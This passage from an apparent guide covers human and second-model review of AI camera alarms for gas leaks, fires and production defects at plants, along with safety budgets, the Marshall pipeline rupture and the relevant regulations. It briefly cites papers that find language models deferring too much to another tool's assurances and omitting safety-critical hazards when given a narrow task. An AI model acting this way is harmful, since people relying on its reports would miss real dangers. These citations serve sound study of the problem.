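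It may help to show people the raw clip and ask for a quick answer before the software's mark appears, since people who commit to a view first tend to rely less on the software. This adds only a few seconds to each alarm, which is manageable at 29 alarms a day but less so at 288. The plant can also use the first answers to measure over-reliance, by tracking how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes this measure.

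The clip should start at least half a minute before the alarm. A reviewer can rarely recognise gas in a still image, and the start of an event often shows its cause, such as a vent opening or a truck pulling up. A steady plume may also be clearest in the first seconds, because it fades from processed video.

Reviewers also need a "cannot tell" option so that they don't have to guess. Suppose that at the invented site they confirm 85% of real alarms, dismiss 3% and can't tell in the other 12%. Of the false alarms, they confirm 2%, dismiss 90% and can't tell in 8%. If someone visits the site for every confirmed or unclear alarm and always settles the question, the site catches 94% of leaks instead of 92%, but needs about 2.9 visits a day instead of 1.4. With only one leak a month, that is roughly 2,200 extra visits for each extra leak found. An unclear gas alarm should therefore first lead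 to an easier check, such as watching another ten minutes of video, looking at a second camera or reading the pressure data, unless there may be a fire, which can't wait for these checks.

A second look at the same picture is probably not enough. See's experiment also tested repeat inspections guided by the inspectors' confidence, and these did not effectively improve accuracy. An unclear case needs new information, as when Sandia takes the part off the line.

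Long shifts reduce accuracy. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection. Reviewing 29 short clips spread over a day is well within that limit, but watching live feeds or hours of recordings may exceed it. See and colleagues also warn that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise more false alarms when they have too much, so a plant should test how much time to allow per clip before setting a rule.

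### Planting known events

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers perform is to mix clips of known leaks in with the real alarms. Becker and colleagues describe a similar practice at airports in many countries, where software adds a fictitious weapon to some X-ray images of bags and shows a message that it was fictitious once screeners report it. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

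Planted events may also make people better at finding real ones. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched for two kinds of rare target among 24 letters. When the researchers added 50 images with known targets to 150 ordinary images, the students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary ones, up from 68.0%, with no significant change in false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel less rare.

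The benefit of planting images did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. In another experiment, with 160 students, those who saw planted images of only one kind of target got no better at finding the other. If a site plants only clips of dark plumes, its staff may therefore get no better at detecting bright ones. The planted clips should cover bright and dark gas, faint leaks, smoke without flames, night and bad weather.

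Planting two clips a day at the invented site would raise the share of clips with a real or recorded event from about 0.1% to about 6%. If four reviewers share the work equally, each sees 29 planted clips in about two months. A reviewer who catches all 29 has shown, with 95% confidence, a detection rate above 90% for similar clips. The system must reveal that a clip was planted as soon as the reviewer has answered, before anyone calls out a crew. It must never delay a real alarm to show a planted clip.

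Measuring how well reviewers perform at work is also better than using tests to select people who are naturally good at it. In studies of more than 1,000 US airport screeners described by See and colleagues, no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

Plants should be careful about giving reviewers feedback on anything other than planted events. Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Since nearly all alarms are false, repeatedly telling reviewers that an alarm was only steam may teach them to expect steam. It seems safer to give prompt feedback on planted events and summarize the rest periodically, though the evidence on summaries comes from a single publication.

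The main alternative to planting known targets is having two people review each alarm. According to Becker and colleagues, the evidence is inconclusive on whether this reduces the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening. However, planting is usually cheaper and gives each reviewer a score.

### Looking for events that raised no alarm

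Better review of alarms doesn't help find leaks that the detector missed. Reviewing a random sample of recordings rarely finds them either if they are brief. If the invented site's detector missed a one-minute leak, a review of 1,000 random minutes from the month's 864,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. For an hour-long leak, the chance would be about 7%.

Random review works much better for leaks that persist. A leak in view of one camera all month appears in one of every 20 recorded minutes at the site, so 59 random minutes have a 95% chance of including it, though the reviewer still has to recognise it. A few clips from each camera are therefore worth reviewing every week, taken when the gas and the background are likely to differ in temperature.

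For brief events, reviewing minutes that almost raised an alarm is more efficient than reviewing a random sample. At the invented site, about 7,800 normal minutes a month score between 2.33 and 3.09, as would 86% of the leaks the detector misses. Reviewing 1,000 minutes from this range gives about an 11% chance of including a given missed one-minute leak, nearly 100 times the chance with a random sample. This works only if the leak raised the score, and a plume without contrast may score no higher than an empty scene.

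To find misses that don't show up in the scores, a plant needs staged events or an inspection that doesn't use the camera system. A staged gas release also tests every step from detecting the gas to a person answering the alarm, rather than only the reviewer, as a planted clip does.

An independent survey gives a rough estimate of how much the cameras miss. Suppose a handheld survey finds ten leaks that were in view and large enough for the cameras to detect, and the cameras had already reported six of them. Their detection rate is about 60%, although with only ten leaks it could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The true rate is probably lower, because both the cameras and the surveyor can miss a leak in front of a difficult background. The surveyor shouldn't see the cameras' reports beforehand, or the comparison will be unreliable.

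A different kind of survey can reveal much larger gaps. *A Comparison of the Effectiveness of Regulated OGI Leak Detection and Repair* (Wilde, Tyner and colleagues, 2024) compared companies' reports from routine handheld surveys with aircraft laser measurements of the same sites. Carleton University reports that detected emissions fell by 50% over three years of data at sites with about three handheld surveys a year. Yet the aircraft found 12 times as much methane as the handheld surveys, and four times as much after the researchers excluded sources that the surveys weren't meant to cover.

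The ratio of four compares amounts of gas, so it doesn't mean that surveyors missed three out of every four leaks. The handheld surveys found many small leaks, while the aircraft found fewer sources. Some sources may also have been active only on the day of the flight. But a site that relied only on its own surveys would have badly misjudged its emissions, even though its leak counts were improving.

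| Check | Misses it can reveal | Misses it may leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes that scored just below the threshold | Weak or brief events that raised the score | Events with ordinary scores |
| Random clips from every camera | Leaks that persist for days | Brief events, gas with no contrast |
| Staged events | Failures in the conditions and places tested | Failures elsewhere |
| Handheld survey | Small leaks, equipment outside the cameras' view | Leaks that stop before the visit |
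| Aerial survey | Large sources, including high or hidden ones | Small leaks, intermittent sources |

Maintenance records and other sensors can also reveal fires and equipment faults that the camera missed. If a heat detector trips or a bearing fails and the camera raised no alarm, someone should retrieve the video and find out why. On a production line, customer returns and later inspections can reveal misses if staff can trace each item back to its image.

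### A second model as the reviewer

A second model could review the alarms instead of a person. It responds within seconds, runs at night and doesn't get tired. At 29 alarms a day it would save little time, since a person spending 30 seconds on each would finish in less than 15 minutes. It would save much more if the first stage had a very low threshold. In the example based on the fabric inspection system, the first stage would pass on 14,200 images a day, and a person would need 59 hours to check them at 15 seconds each.

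However, the model has to be accurate enough. If it confirmed 70% of real alarms and 30% of false ones, in line with GPT-5.5's benchmark score, the invented site would catch only 68% of leaks and still have almost nine false alarms a day. A model trained for the task could do far better.

Even an accurate second model may share errors with the first. Suppose it confirms 5% of false alarms on average test footage, but a fifth of the site's false alarms come from a kind of steam that both models mistake for gas. The second model would then confirm about seven false alarms a day instead of 1.4. Shared errors can also cause leaks to be missed. If both models were trained mostly on videos of dark plumes, the second may reject the few bright plumes that the first detects. The risk is greatest when a vendor builds both models from the same footage.

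A person can make some of the same errors as the detector, since neither can see gas that has no contrast with its background. But a person can also know that the vent opens at six every morning, or call the technician standing next to it. A model could use some of this information if the plant connected it to the process data. A second type of sensor would probably add more information than a second model looking at the same pixels.

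*Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 paper, examines whether language models that check code for security flaws rely too much on the assurances of another tool. It reports that the models defer asymmetrically to the tool's evidence. It also tests remedies, including one used with people, which is to have the model commit to an answer before seeing the tool's evidence. A plant can do the equivalent by giving the second model the raw clip without the first model's score or marks.

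*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) finds that models given a narrow task can omit safety-critical signals that they would otherwise report. If operators ask a model only whether a cloud is steam or gas, it might not mention the flames behind it. Operators should therefore also ask the model to report any other hazard, and test whether it does so with clips that contain one. Neither paper measures how often such errors would occur with plant cameras.

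For gas and fire, a second model is better used to filter alarms before a person reviews them. Suppose the invented site lowered its threshold to 2.33, and a second model removed 90% of the 288 false alarms a day and kept 99% of the real ones. The person would again review about 29 false alarms a day, but would receive alarms for 98.6% of leaks instead of 97.2%. The gain disappears if the model keeps less than about 97.6% of real alarms. To show with 95% confidence that it keeps more than that, the plant would have to test it on about 120 recorded or staged leaks without it wrongly rejecting any. Those leaks should include faint ones that only the lower threshold catches.

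People should also check some of the alarms that the model rejects, mainly to learn what it is rejecting. Even if the model wrongly rejected 5% of real alarms, it would do so only about once every 20 months at the invented site, so a small sample would almost never include one. Planted clips that pass through the model first are a much better test of whether it rejects real alarms.

Fully replacing people with software is easier to justify on a production line where a later inspection catches most escaped defects and a wrong rejection wastes only one part. Sandia's project leader told Buntz that the laboratory might reconsider the need for people once results are consistent and no defects get through. To know that none get through, Sandia would still need people or other instruments to inspect parts the software has passed.

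## Deciding who acts on an alarm and how fast

Before deciding who acts on an alarm, plant managers should work out whether anyone has time to check it. A one-minute review does no harm if the alarm is for a slow gas leak, but it may take all the time available to stop a fire.

It starts by estimating how long the hazard takes, from its beginning, to do serious harm. It then subtracts the longest likely delay at each step:

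- detection, including any time when the camera is pointing elsewhere
- the queue, while the alarm waits for someone to look at it
- the review itself
- the response, such as closing a valve or driving to the site

If time remains, a person can verify the alarm before anyone acts. Otherwise, the plant has to shorten one of the delays or act without a review.

### How long the hazard allows

Process engineers call the time available the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it as

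(value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) / rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow give the example of a gas compressor with an alarm at 80 °C and a maximum permitted temperature of 120 °C. If the temperature rose by, say, 8 °C a minute, there would be five minutes to act. They check such estimates with a simulation of the plant, because the rate can change as a fault develops.

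The 2007 edition of EEMUA 191 recommends a process safety time of at least 20 to 30 minutes if an operator's response to an alarm is to count as a safety measure. That time has to cover noticing the alarm, understanding the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. One study simulated three faults in a unit that separates xylene, and the process safety time was well below the minimum in each case. The study concluded that the plant could not count on an operator for any of them.

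The formula and the definition in EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* both count time from the alarm. A camera pointing elsewhere can't raise an alarm, so the plant should count from the start of the event instead. Cameras also rarely measure a quantity with a known limit, so the time estimate usually has to come from modelling how a fire or gas cloud grows, and it will be rough.

A camera that cycles through eight views, spending two minutes on each, leaves every view unwatched for 14 minutes of each 16-minute round. The table compares this camera with a fixed one that monitors a compressor building for gas.

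| Invented example | Touring camera (minutes) | Fixed camera (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the gas could explode | 20 | 20 |
| Longest time the view is unwatched | 14 | 0 |
| Longest wait for the software's decision | 1 | 1 |
| Queue | 2 | 2 |
| Review | 1 | 1 |
| Closing the valves | 3 | 3 |
| Time left | −1 | 13 |

The touring camera leaves no time for a review. Automatic action would leave two minutes to spare. Moving four of its views to a second camera would be better, because it would cut the unwatched time to six minutes and leave seven minutes to spare even with a review.

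Using the average delay instead of the longest would hide the problem. If a leak starts at a random moment, the camera returns on average only about six minutes later. The budget also depends on the software detecting the leak on the first visit. If the software misses it, the camera returns about 16 minutes later, which is too late even for automatic action.

The fixed camera leaves enough time for a review, but the operator has only 16 minutes between the alarm and when the valves must start to close. That is less than EEMUA's minimum, so the plant shouldn't rely on the operator alone. It also needs a safeguard that closes the valves automatically, such as a gas detector. Alarms can also wait in the queue for much longer than two minutes. If fog sets off all 20 cameras at the invented site and each review takes a minute, the last alarm waits 19 minutes.

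Automatic action takes time too. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, adds up the delays of the sensor, the logic and the device that acts, such as a valve. The total has to stay within the process safety time even at the end of the equipment's service life, when valves may stick and dirt may have slowed the sensors. A common rule of thumb is that a new system should use no more than half of that time.

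Dearden finds this rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the type of equipment and how long it stays in service. Over ten years, the rule allows for delays that grow by about 7% a year, but Dearden suggests assuming only 0.5% a year for equipment with no particular reason to slow down. In the example, valves that take three minutes to close when new would take six after ten years of 7% growth. Automatic action with the touring camera would then take 21 minutes, one more than the hazard allows.

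### Acting first, checking first or setting a timer

A plant can act on an alarm at once and verify it afterwards, verify it before acting, or act only if nobody answers within a set time. The choice depends on how much harm a delay would cause and how much a false stop would cost.

NPR's *'It can outthink me'* describes cameras at GE Appliances' Roper plant in LaFayette, Georgia, that check for mistakes such as the wrong gasket on an oven. When a camera detects one, the system stops that part of the line without waiting for a person to check, and plays loud music to call staff. The company says halting a single assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute, though stopping only part of a line may cost less. The article gives no false-alarm rate, so the cost of false stops is unclear.

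Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *D* the extra harm if a real alarm waits for a check, and *C* the cost of a false stop. Acting first is cheaper if

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose a false stop lasts two minutes and costs $600 to $1,000 at GE's rates. Suppose also that checking an alarm takes one minute, during which the line fits the wrong gasket to two more ovens, each of which costs $100 to fix. *D* is then $200, and acting first pays only if more than 75% to 83% of alarms are real. If no later inspection would catch the ovens and each cost $1,500 in repairs and complaints, *D* would be $3,000, and acting first would pay if more than 17% to 25% of alarms were real.

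The formula leaves out real alarms that the reviewer wrongly dismisses, so checking first is somewhat worse than it looks. It also leaves out the danger that stopping and restarting a chemical process can pose, which *C* should include.

At the invented site, only one alarm in 890 is real at a threshold of 3.09. Acting before anyone checks would make sense only if the delay from checking a real alarm did more harm than 889 false stops. At a threshold of 4.26, there are about 11 false alarms for each real one, so the delay would only have to do more harm than about 11 false stops. A plant that wants automatic action should therefore reduce false alarms first. It can also limit the automatic step to something less disruptive, such as halting nearby welding, and leave the full shutdown until someone has checked.

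A timer is a compromise in which an alarm starts a countdown and the system acts unless someone rejects the alarm before it ends. In the compressor building, the fixed camera allows at most 16 minutes for the countdown, so a five-minute timer would leave a good margin. The same timer would be too long for the touring camera, which allows only two minutes.

Timers work badly when false alarms are frequent. If operators failed to answer 2% of false alarms in time, 29 false alarms a day would cause about 17 false shutdowns a month. At the threshold of 4.26, which gives 9 false alarms a month, there would be about one false shutdown every six months. Fog makes the problem worse because it can set off many alarms at once. If 20 arrive together and an operator takes a minute to check each one, a five-minute timer will run out before 15 of them are checked.

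A busy operator may silence the sound without looking at the video, so silencing it shouldn't stop the countdown. Only a recorded decision that the alarm is false should stop the countdown, and an answer of "cannot tell" should leave it running.

| Rule | Costs it suits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, verify afterwards | A delay does great harm, or a stop is cheap and safe | Repeated assembly fault, fire that a second detector confirms | Staff may disable it after too many false stops |
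| Verify before acting | A false stop costs a lot, and a delay does little harm | Small outdoor gas leak | The reviewer may dismiss a real alarm |
| Act if nobody answers in time | A miss is very costly, but there are a few minutes to check | Gas in a compressor building under a fixed camera | Many alarms at once |

### Confirmation by a second instrument

A second detector can confirm an alarm faster than a person can. Suppose each detector catches 97% of real events and their errors are independent. Both will catch a given event 94% of the time (0.97²), and at least one will catch it 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.03²). With three detectors, at least two will catch it 99.7% of the time (0.97³ + 3 × 0.97² × 0.03).

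| What raises an alarm | Probability of detection | False alarms per million decisions | False alarms at the invented site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 97% | 1,000 | 29 a day |
| Both of two | 94% | 1 | One every 35 days |
| Either of two | 99.9% | About 2,000 | 58 a day |
| Any two of three | 99.7% | 3 | One every 12 days |

Requiring two of three detectors to alarm looks best because it improves on a single detector in both respects, but all three must cover the same place. A plant with only two detectors can respond differently when they disagree. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) treats disagreement between two neural networks as a separate "undecided" result. At the invented site, the system could act at once when both detectors alarm and send the case to a reviewer when only one does. It would act at once on 94% of real events and send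 almost 6% to review, along with about 58 false alarms a day.

All these figures depend on the two detectors' errors being independent. Suppose that a tenth of each detector's false positives come from fog that sets off both. Requiring an alarm from both then produces about three false alarms a day instead of one every 35 days. Suppose also that both detectors miss the same 1% of events, for example because the plume has no contrast. Accepting an alarm from either then catches 99.0% of events instead of 99.9%, so the system misses more than ten times as many.

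Software engineers have faced this problem too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment that tested whether separate versions of a program fail independently. Among the 24 versions that failed at least once, simultaneous failures were significantly more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. The paper also cites later work in which using several versions still improved reliability. A second camera probably helps too, though less than one would expect from the table.

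Running two different programs doesn't help if both receive the same bad picture. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that vote, argues that diversity among the voters does not remove shared failures when they all use the same faulty evidence. Running two copies of the same program helps even less. According to *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, two identical networks should disagree only because of random hardware errors. Training both programs on the same footage is also a problem, as it is when a second model reviews alarms.

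The second instrument should therefore measure something else, such as heat, pressure or gas concentration at a fixed point, and have its own power supply and network connection. If an alarm requires both detectors and one loses power, the system can't raise an alarm. The plant should then rely on the working detector and call someone to repair the other.

The second instrument's delay also counts against the time budget. If gas takes six minutes to reach a point sensor, an alarm that requires both comes at least six minutes after the leak starts. If the sensor detects no gas, the camera may still be right, since the wind may be carrying the gas away from the sensor.

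### Following up a gas detection

Under MATM-018, RedLook's approved method, a person checks each detection at the site. The software sends an alarm by email and to the control computer, with a picture, the time and the location. EPA requires operators to follow up on every detection, whatever the estimated size of the leak.

Under the method's example monitoring plan, someone follows up a detection by surveying every component within one metre of the detected location, using either a handheld infrared camera or Method 21, EPA's procedure for checking components with a gas analyser. If the detection is at a part of the site with a storage tank, they also inspect tank covers and vent pipework within half a metre. For vent pipework, they have to check the whole connected system for defects by eye and for gas with an instrument.

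A one-metre survey radius is small for a plume that drifts with the wind. In the METEC trial, 26 of RedLook's 189 correct detections identified the right group of equipment but not the right unit. A survey within a metre of the wrong unit could find nothing, and staff might then record a real alarm as false. If the survey finds nothing, they should search farther upwind and consider whether the leak is intermittent before they close the alarm.

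The method is for complying with emission rules, not for emergency shutdown. A screening can last five days, and SENSIA has up to five more days to deliver the results, although individual alarms go out during the screening. EPA leaves users to establish safe practices. RedLook can send its alarms to other equipment through a relay, so a plant could connect it to a shutdown system, but EPA's approval doesn't show that RedLook is fast or reliable enough for that.

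### The Marshall rupture

Staff can explain away real alarms even when the rules require them to act. On 25 July 2010, an Enbridge crude oil pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan. Enbridge's control room in Edmonton, Canada, did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). About 3.2 million litres of oil escaped, and the clean-up cost more than $767 million.

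The alarms came from pressure sensors and from software that compared the measured flow of oil with the expected flow, not from cameras. But the staff faced the same problem as someone reviewing camera alarms, because most of their leak alarms had harmless causes.

The corroded, cracked pipe broke at 5:58 pm during a planned shutdown. Several alarms appeared almost at once, and a severe leak alarm followed within five minutes. An analyst advising the operators attributed the leak alarm to column separation, a pocket of vapour in a pipeline that isn't completely full. The alarm then cleared by itself, as this software's alarms do when the oil stops flowing. Nobody discussed it again on that shift, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

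The next shift restarted the pipeline at 4:04 am. One of its two shift leads later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the leak alarm at the handover. New leak alarms began within eight minutes. Enbridge's rules required staff to shut the pipeline down if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes. The staff instead used a draft procedure that allowed more time, and they pumped for about an hour. By then, oil was entering the pipeline at about 1.5 million litres an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 269,000 litres since the restart. Under another Enbridge procedure, a difference of more than 10% counted as a confirmed leak.

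When the supervisor on call joined the discussion, a second analyst said the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor approved another restart, which lasted about half an hour. Afterwards the operator told a colleague at the terminal, "Something about this feels wrong."

On the third shift, an operator checked the earlier records, saw the sudden drop in pressure and told a shift lead. Another shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline. The manager didn't think so, partly because nobody had phoned to report a spill, and agreed to a third restart. Before the restart could happen, a gas company worker called to report oil in a creek. Staff closed valves on both sides of the break within about a minute.

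Local people had been reporting a strong smell to the emergency services since 9:25 the evening before. Firefighters searched with a combustible-gas meter and found nothing, but the meter probably couldn't have detected the oil unless it was very close. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already responded. Neither the firefighters nor the dispatchers contacted Enbridge.

Staff could not easily disprove the column-separation theory with the evidence they were using, because a rupture also leaves a void in the pipe and produces similar readings. The theory also gave them a reason to distrust the leak software, so further alarms from it did not change their minds. The NTSB points out that the land around Marshall is fairly flat, which makes column separation less likely there, but the operators did not check the elevation profile before accepting the explanation.

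Frequent false alarms made the mistake easier. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports a safety expert's remark that leak alarms are false 99 times out of 100, a rough figure for pipelines in general. But Enbridge had attributed only three alarms on this pipeline to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, so sending someone to look each time would have meant three trips. About 81% of the oil entered the broken pipeline during the two restarts, so an inspection before the first one could have prevented most of the spill.

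Enbridge adopted the ten-minute limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when its staff also blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. By 2010, according to one operator, staff had become used to exceeding the limit. After Marshall, Enbridge barred staff from overriding approved procedures and introduced written records for shift changes. It also told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid. That rule stops analysts from proposing a restart, but it would not have prevented the main error at Marshall, which was calling a valid alarm false.

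### Who may dismiss an alarm

Marshall suggests some rules for camera alarms. The table applies them to gas alarms at the invented site when the time budget allows a check. A timer or automatic action takes priority over the table.

| Situation | Who may dismiss the alarm | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm from a place | Reviewer | A harmless cause that explains this alarm |
| Reviewer can't find the cause | Shift supervisor | New information from another instrument or a person at the site |
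| Second unexplained alarm from the same place within a day | Person responsible for the hazard | A site inspection |
| A different kind of instrument also indicates a leak | Person responsible for the hazard | A site inspection, with the equipment stopped until it is complete |

Evidence that an alarm has a harmless cause should be something a real leak would be unlikely to produce. A cloud's resemblance to steam isn't enough, because escaping gas can look the same. Video of the cloud coming from a vent, together with a process record that the vent opened at that moment, is much stronger evidence. Even then, the reviewer should check that nothing else in view is leaking.

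Staff should never dismiss an alarm just because it has cleared, since the wind may have changed or the camera may have moved on. A lack of phone calls is not enough either, because it means little at a remote site at night. If the software is unreliable in the current conditions, the alarm is still unexplained and someone has to check in another way.

An expert may advise on what an alarm means, but the person who decides should also look at the video and the other readings. At Marshall, the supervisor had the authority to decide but deferred to the analyst. When an alarm goes to a more senior person, that person should see the original evidence before hearing anyone else's explanation.

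The rule for repeated alarms should count only unexplained ones. Each camera at the invented site raises about 1.4 false alarms a day, so if every alarm counted, about eight cameras would reach two alarms each day. If reviewers can't explain 8% of false alarms, as in the earlier example, and those alarms are independent, some camera at the site would reach two unexplained alarms in a day about once every eight days. This would happen more often if the alarms clustered, but an inspection every few days is still manageable.

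Unexplained alarms should stay open when the shift changes. The outgoing shift should hand them over in writing, with the evidence and the name of anyone who has dismissed an earlier alarm from the same place. If an alarm has stopped equipment, only the person responsible for the hazard should approve a restart, and only after someone has inspected the site. The people working under a time limit should not be able to extend it, since they are the most likely to believe they need just a few more minutes.

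## What laws and safety standards require

A plant's legal duties depend mainly on how it uses the camera system. The system is advisory if the plant keeps all its other inspections and safeguards and treats the cameras as extra help. It is a means of compliance if it replaces an inspection that the law requires. It is part of a safety function if the plant relies on it to prevent or limit an accident, for example by closing a valve when it detects gas.

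One camera can have several roles, and a role can change even if the equipment stays the same. If a plant cancels its evening gas patrol because cameras now cover the area, it relies on those cameras for safety, even if the manual calls them advisory. Staff should record the role of each alarm and review that role whenever another safeguard is removed.

### Advisory systems

Few laws deal specifically with advisory cameras. Under the EU's AI Act, any company that uses an AI system must support its staff's understanding of AI. It must take measures that suit its staff and the system's use, but under this year's amendments it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of these amendments.

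An advisory alarm can still create duties under other laws. US pipeline safety rules require operators to repair hazardous leaks promptly, however they are found. After an accident, a company that ignored camera alarms might be harder to defend than one that never installed cameras.

### Replacing a required leak survey

EPA's rules require regular leak surveys at many oil and gas well sites, production facilities and compressor stations, usually with a handheld instrument. Section 60.5398b of Title 40 of the US Code of Federal Regulations allows an alternative. In a guideline of June 2026, EPA (2026) explains that operators may use an approved technology instead of the required monitoring or alongside it. The process works like this:

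1. A technology developer or a site's operator applies to EPA with evidence that the method works in the conditions it will meet.
2. EPA approves the method for a stated detection threshold. The less sensitive the method, the more often the operator has to screen the site.
3. The operator writes a monitoring plan and follows the method in place of the ordinary surveys.
4. The operator follows up detections, repairs leaks and keeps records.

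The guideline is advice on how to apply, but an operator who chooses an approved method must follow the regulation. Following section 60.5398b counts as complying with the ordinary survey rule, according to the regulation's text in J. J. Keller's *What fugitive emissions VOC standards apply to the affected facility*. A leak that the camera misses is therefore not in itself a breach of the survey rule, but skipping the handheld survey after a week of rain would be, even if nothing was leaking.

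MATM-018, the approved method for the RedLook camera, can replace surveys of components that might leak and inspections of tank covers and vent systems. For older sites covered by state plans, it applies only once the state has adopted EPA's model rule or otherwise approved the method. The approval does not cover chemical plants in general.

Using the camera for compliance also limits how far a plant can reduce false alarms. Under MATM-018, EPA does not allow detections to be filtered by emission rate "or any other attribute", so a plant shouldn't add its own persistence rule or let a reviewer dismiss a detection remotely because it looks like steam. The plant could still use stricter criteria for a separate control-room alarm. Everyone who operates the system needs a current certificate from SENSIA's training programme.

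The alternative was still available in late 2026. In a final rule of 9 April, EPA (2026) changed some requirements for flares and similar burners but left the rest of the 2024 rule alone. It also restored reporting requirements that a December 2025 amendment had deleted by mistake, so copies of the regulation from between those dates are incomplete. EPA approved RedLook in August under the same provisions. However, EPA announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the 2024 rule more broadly, so operators should check the current text before signing a long contract.

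### Part of a safety function

Engineers usually use IEC 61508 or IEC 61511 to judge whether a camera can be trusted with a safety function. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Neither is a law, but a regulator, a permit or a contract may require a plant to follow them.

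Under the standards, the plant must work out how much risk the safety function has to remove, which determines its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that is rarely needed, each level limits the average chance that it fails when needed. The table also shows how many independent staged events the function would have to detect, without a miss, to support a claim with 95% confidence that it meets that limit.

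| Level | Permitted chance of failure | Staged events without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 to show less than 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 to show less than 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 to show less than 0.1% |

The limits apply to the whole chain, from the sensor to the valve. At the invented site, fog lowers the detector's overall detection rate to about 95%. If the shut-off valve closes 97% of the time, the complete function works for about 92% of leaks, which is barely within SIL 1. If a reviewer must also approve the closure, and confirms 95% of real alarms, the function works for only about 88% of leaks, too few for any SIL. With a camera that detects 90% of leaks of the critical size, any failure elsewhere in the chain would put the function below SIL 1.

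This arithmetic is only a rough check, because the standard's failure limits formally cover random hardware faults, such as a burnt-out circuit. Design and software mistakes don't have a reliable failure rate, so the standard controls them through the development process. Engineers specify exactly what the software must do, build it to match, trace a test to each requirement, and have someone independent assess the result. They then test the function at fixed intervals and control every change.

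A learned detector fits this process badly. Nobody can fully specify which patterns of pixels are a gas plume, so developers train the detector on examples. Reading the code reveals little about how it will behave, because that depends on millions of learned numbers. The same fog can cause several cameras to miss a plume at once, so misses are not random. Retraining the detector can also invalidate earlier tests.

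The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, but only for correcting faults in a system. The entry does not cover gas detection, although people sometimes cite the standard as forbidding AI above SIL 1. The obstacle to using AI for gas detection at these levels is the lack of accepted evidence.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, suggests ways to produce that evidence. It divides AI technology into three classes:

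- Class I: engineers can develop and check it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but other known methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

A plume detector based on a large neural network is probably in Class II at best. The report also grades uses by how much influence the AI has. An AI system that can trigger a shutdown needs much stronger evidence than one that is fully separated from the safety function. Systems with an indirect effect fall between these extremes. An advisory camera could have an indirect effect if operators came to trust it so much that they reacted slowly to an ordinary gas detector.

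The report suggests having a conventional system supervise the AI and take over when necessary. At a plant, a point gas detector could close the valves by itself, and the camera could give an earlier warning but not block the closure.

TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements, so a vendor's claim that its product is "certified to TR 5469" means little. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and a buyer should check which parts have been published. Until certifiers have experience with TS 22440, the cautious choice is to give the camera no credit in the risk calculation. Even for an ordinary control-system function, IEC 61511 caps the credit at a tenfold reduction in risk.

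### When the EU AI Act treats a camera as high-risk

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a plant camera can be high-risk only if it is a safety component. The 2026 amendments define a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A camera that only checks products for scratches normally falls outside this definition because it performs quality control without a safety purpose.

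Besides being a safety component, the camera must fall under one of two annexes to the Act. Annex III covers critical infrastructure, including the supply of gas, water, heating and electricity, but it doesn't mention oil pipelines or chemical plants. Annex I lists EU product laws and applies only where the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The construction products law, which covers many fire detectors, isn't in Annex I, so a fire camera in an ordinary factory may fall outside both annexes.

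For infrastructure, the European Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that the user must be a "critical entity" that a government has designated under a separate directive, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same camera could therefore be high-risk at one gas company and not at another. A company that doesn't want to reveal its designation to a vendor can require a compliant system in the purchase contract.

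The draft is less clear about cameras that only raise alarms. *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission's page of examples, classifies robots that patrol heating plants as not high-risk because they can detect problems but can't intervene. Yet it classifies a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, partly because people could be hurt if the system failed to detect a danger in time. McCann FitzGerald's list of safety functions also includes detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, which is what a gas camera does.

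Those examples are hard to reconcile, but the presence of other safeguards probably matters most. The rules don't cover a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. By that reasoning, they may well not cover a camera in a compressor building that has its own gas detectors, but they probably do cover a camera that is the only gas detection. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so an operator whose camera is a borderline case should get a written legal opinion.

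| Camera | Likely treatment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Checks products for cosmetic defects | Not high-risk | None |
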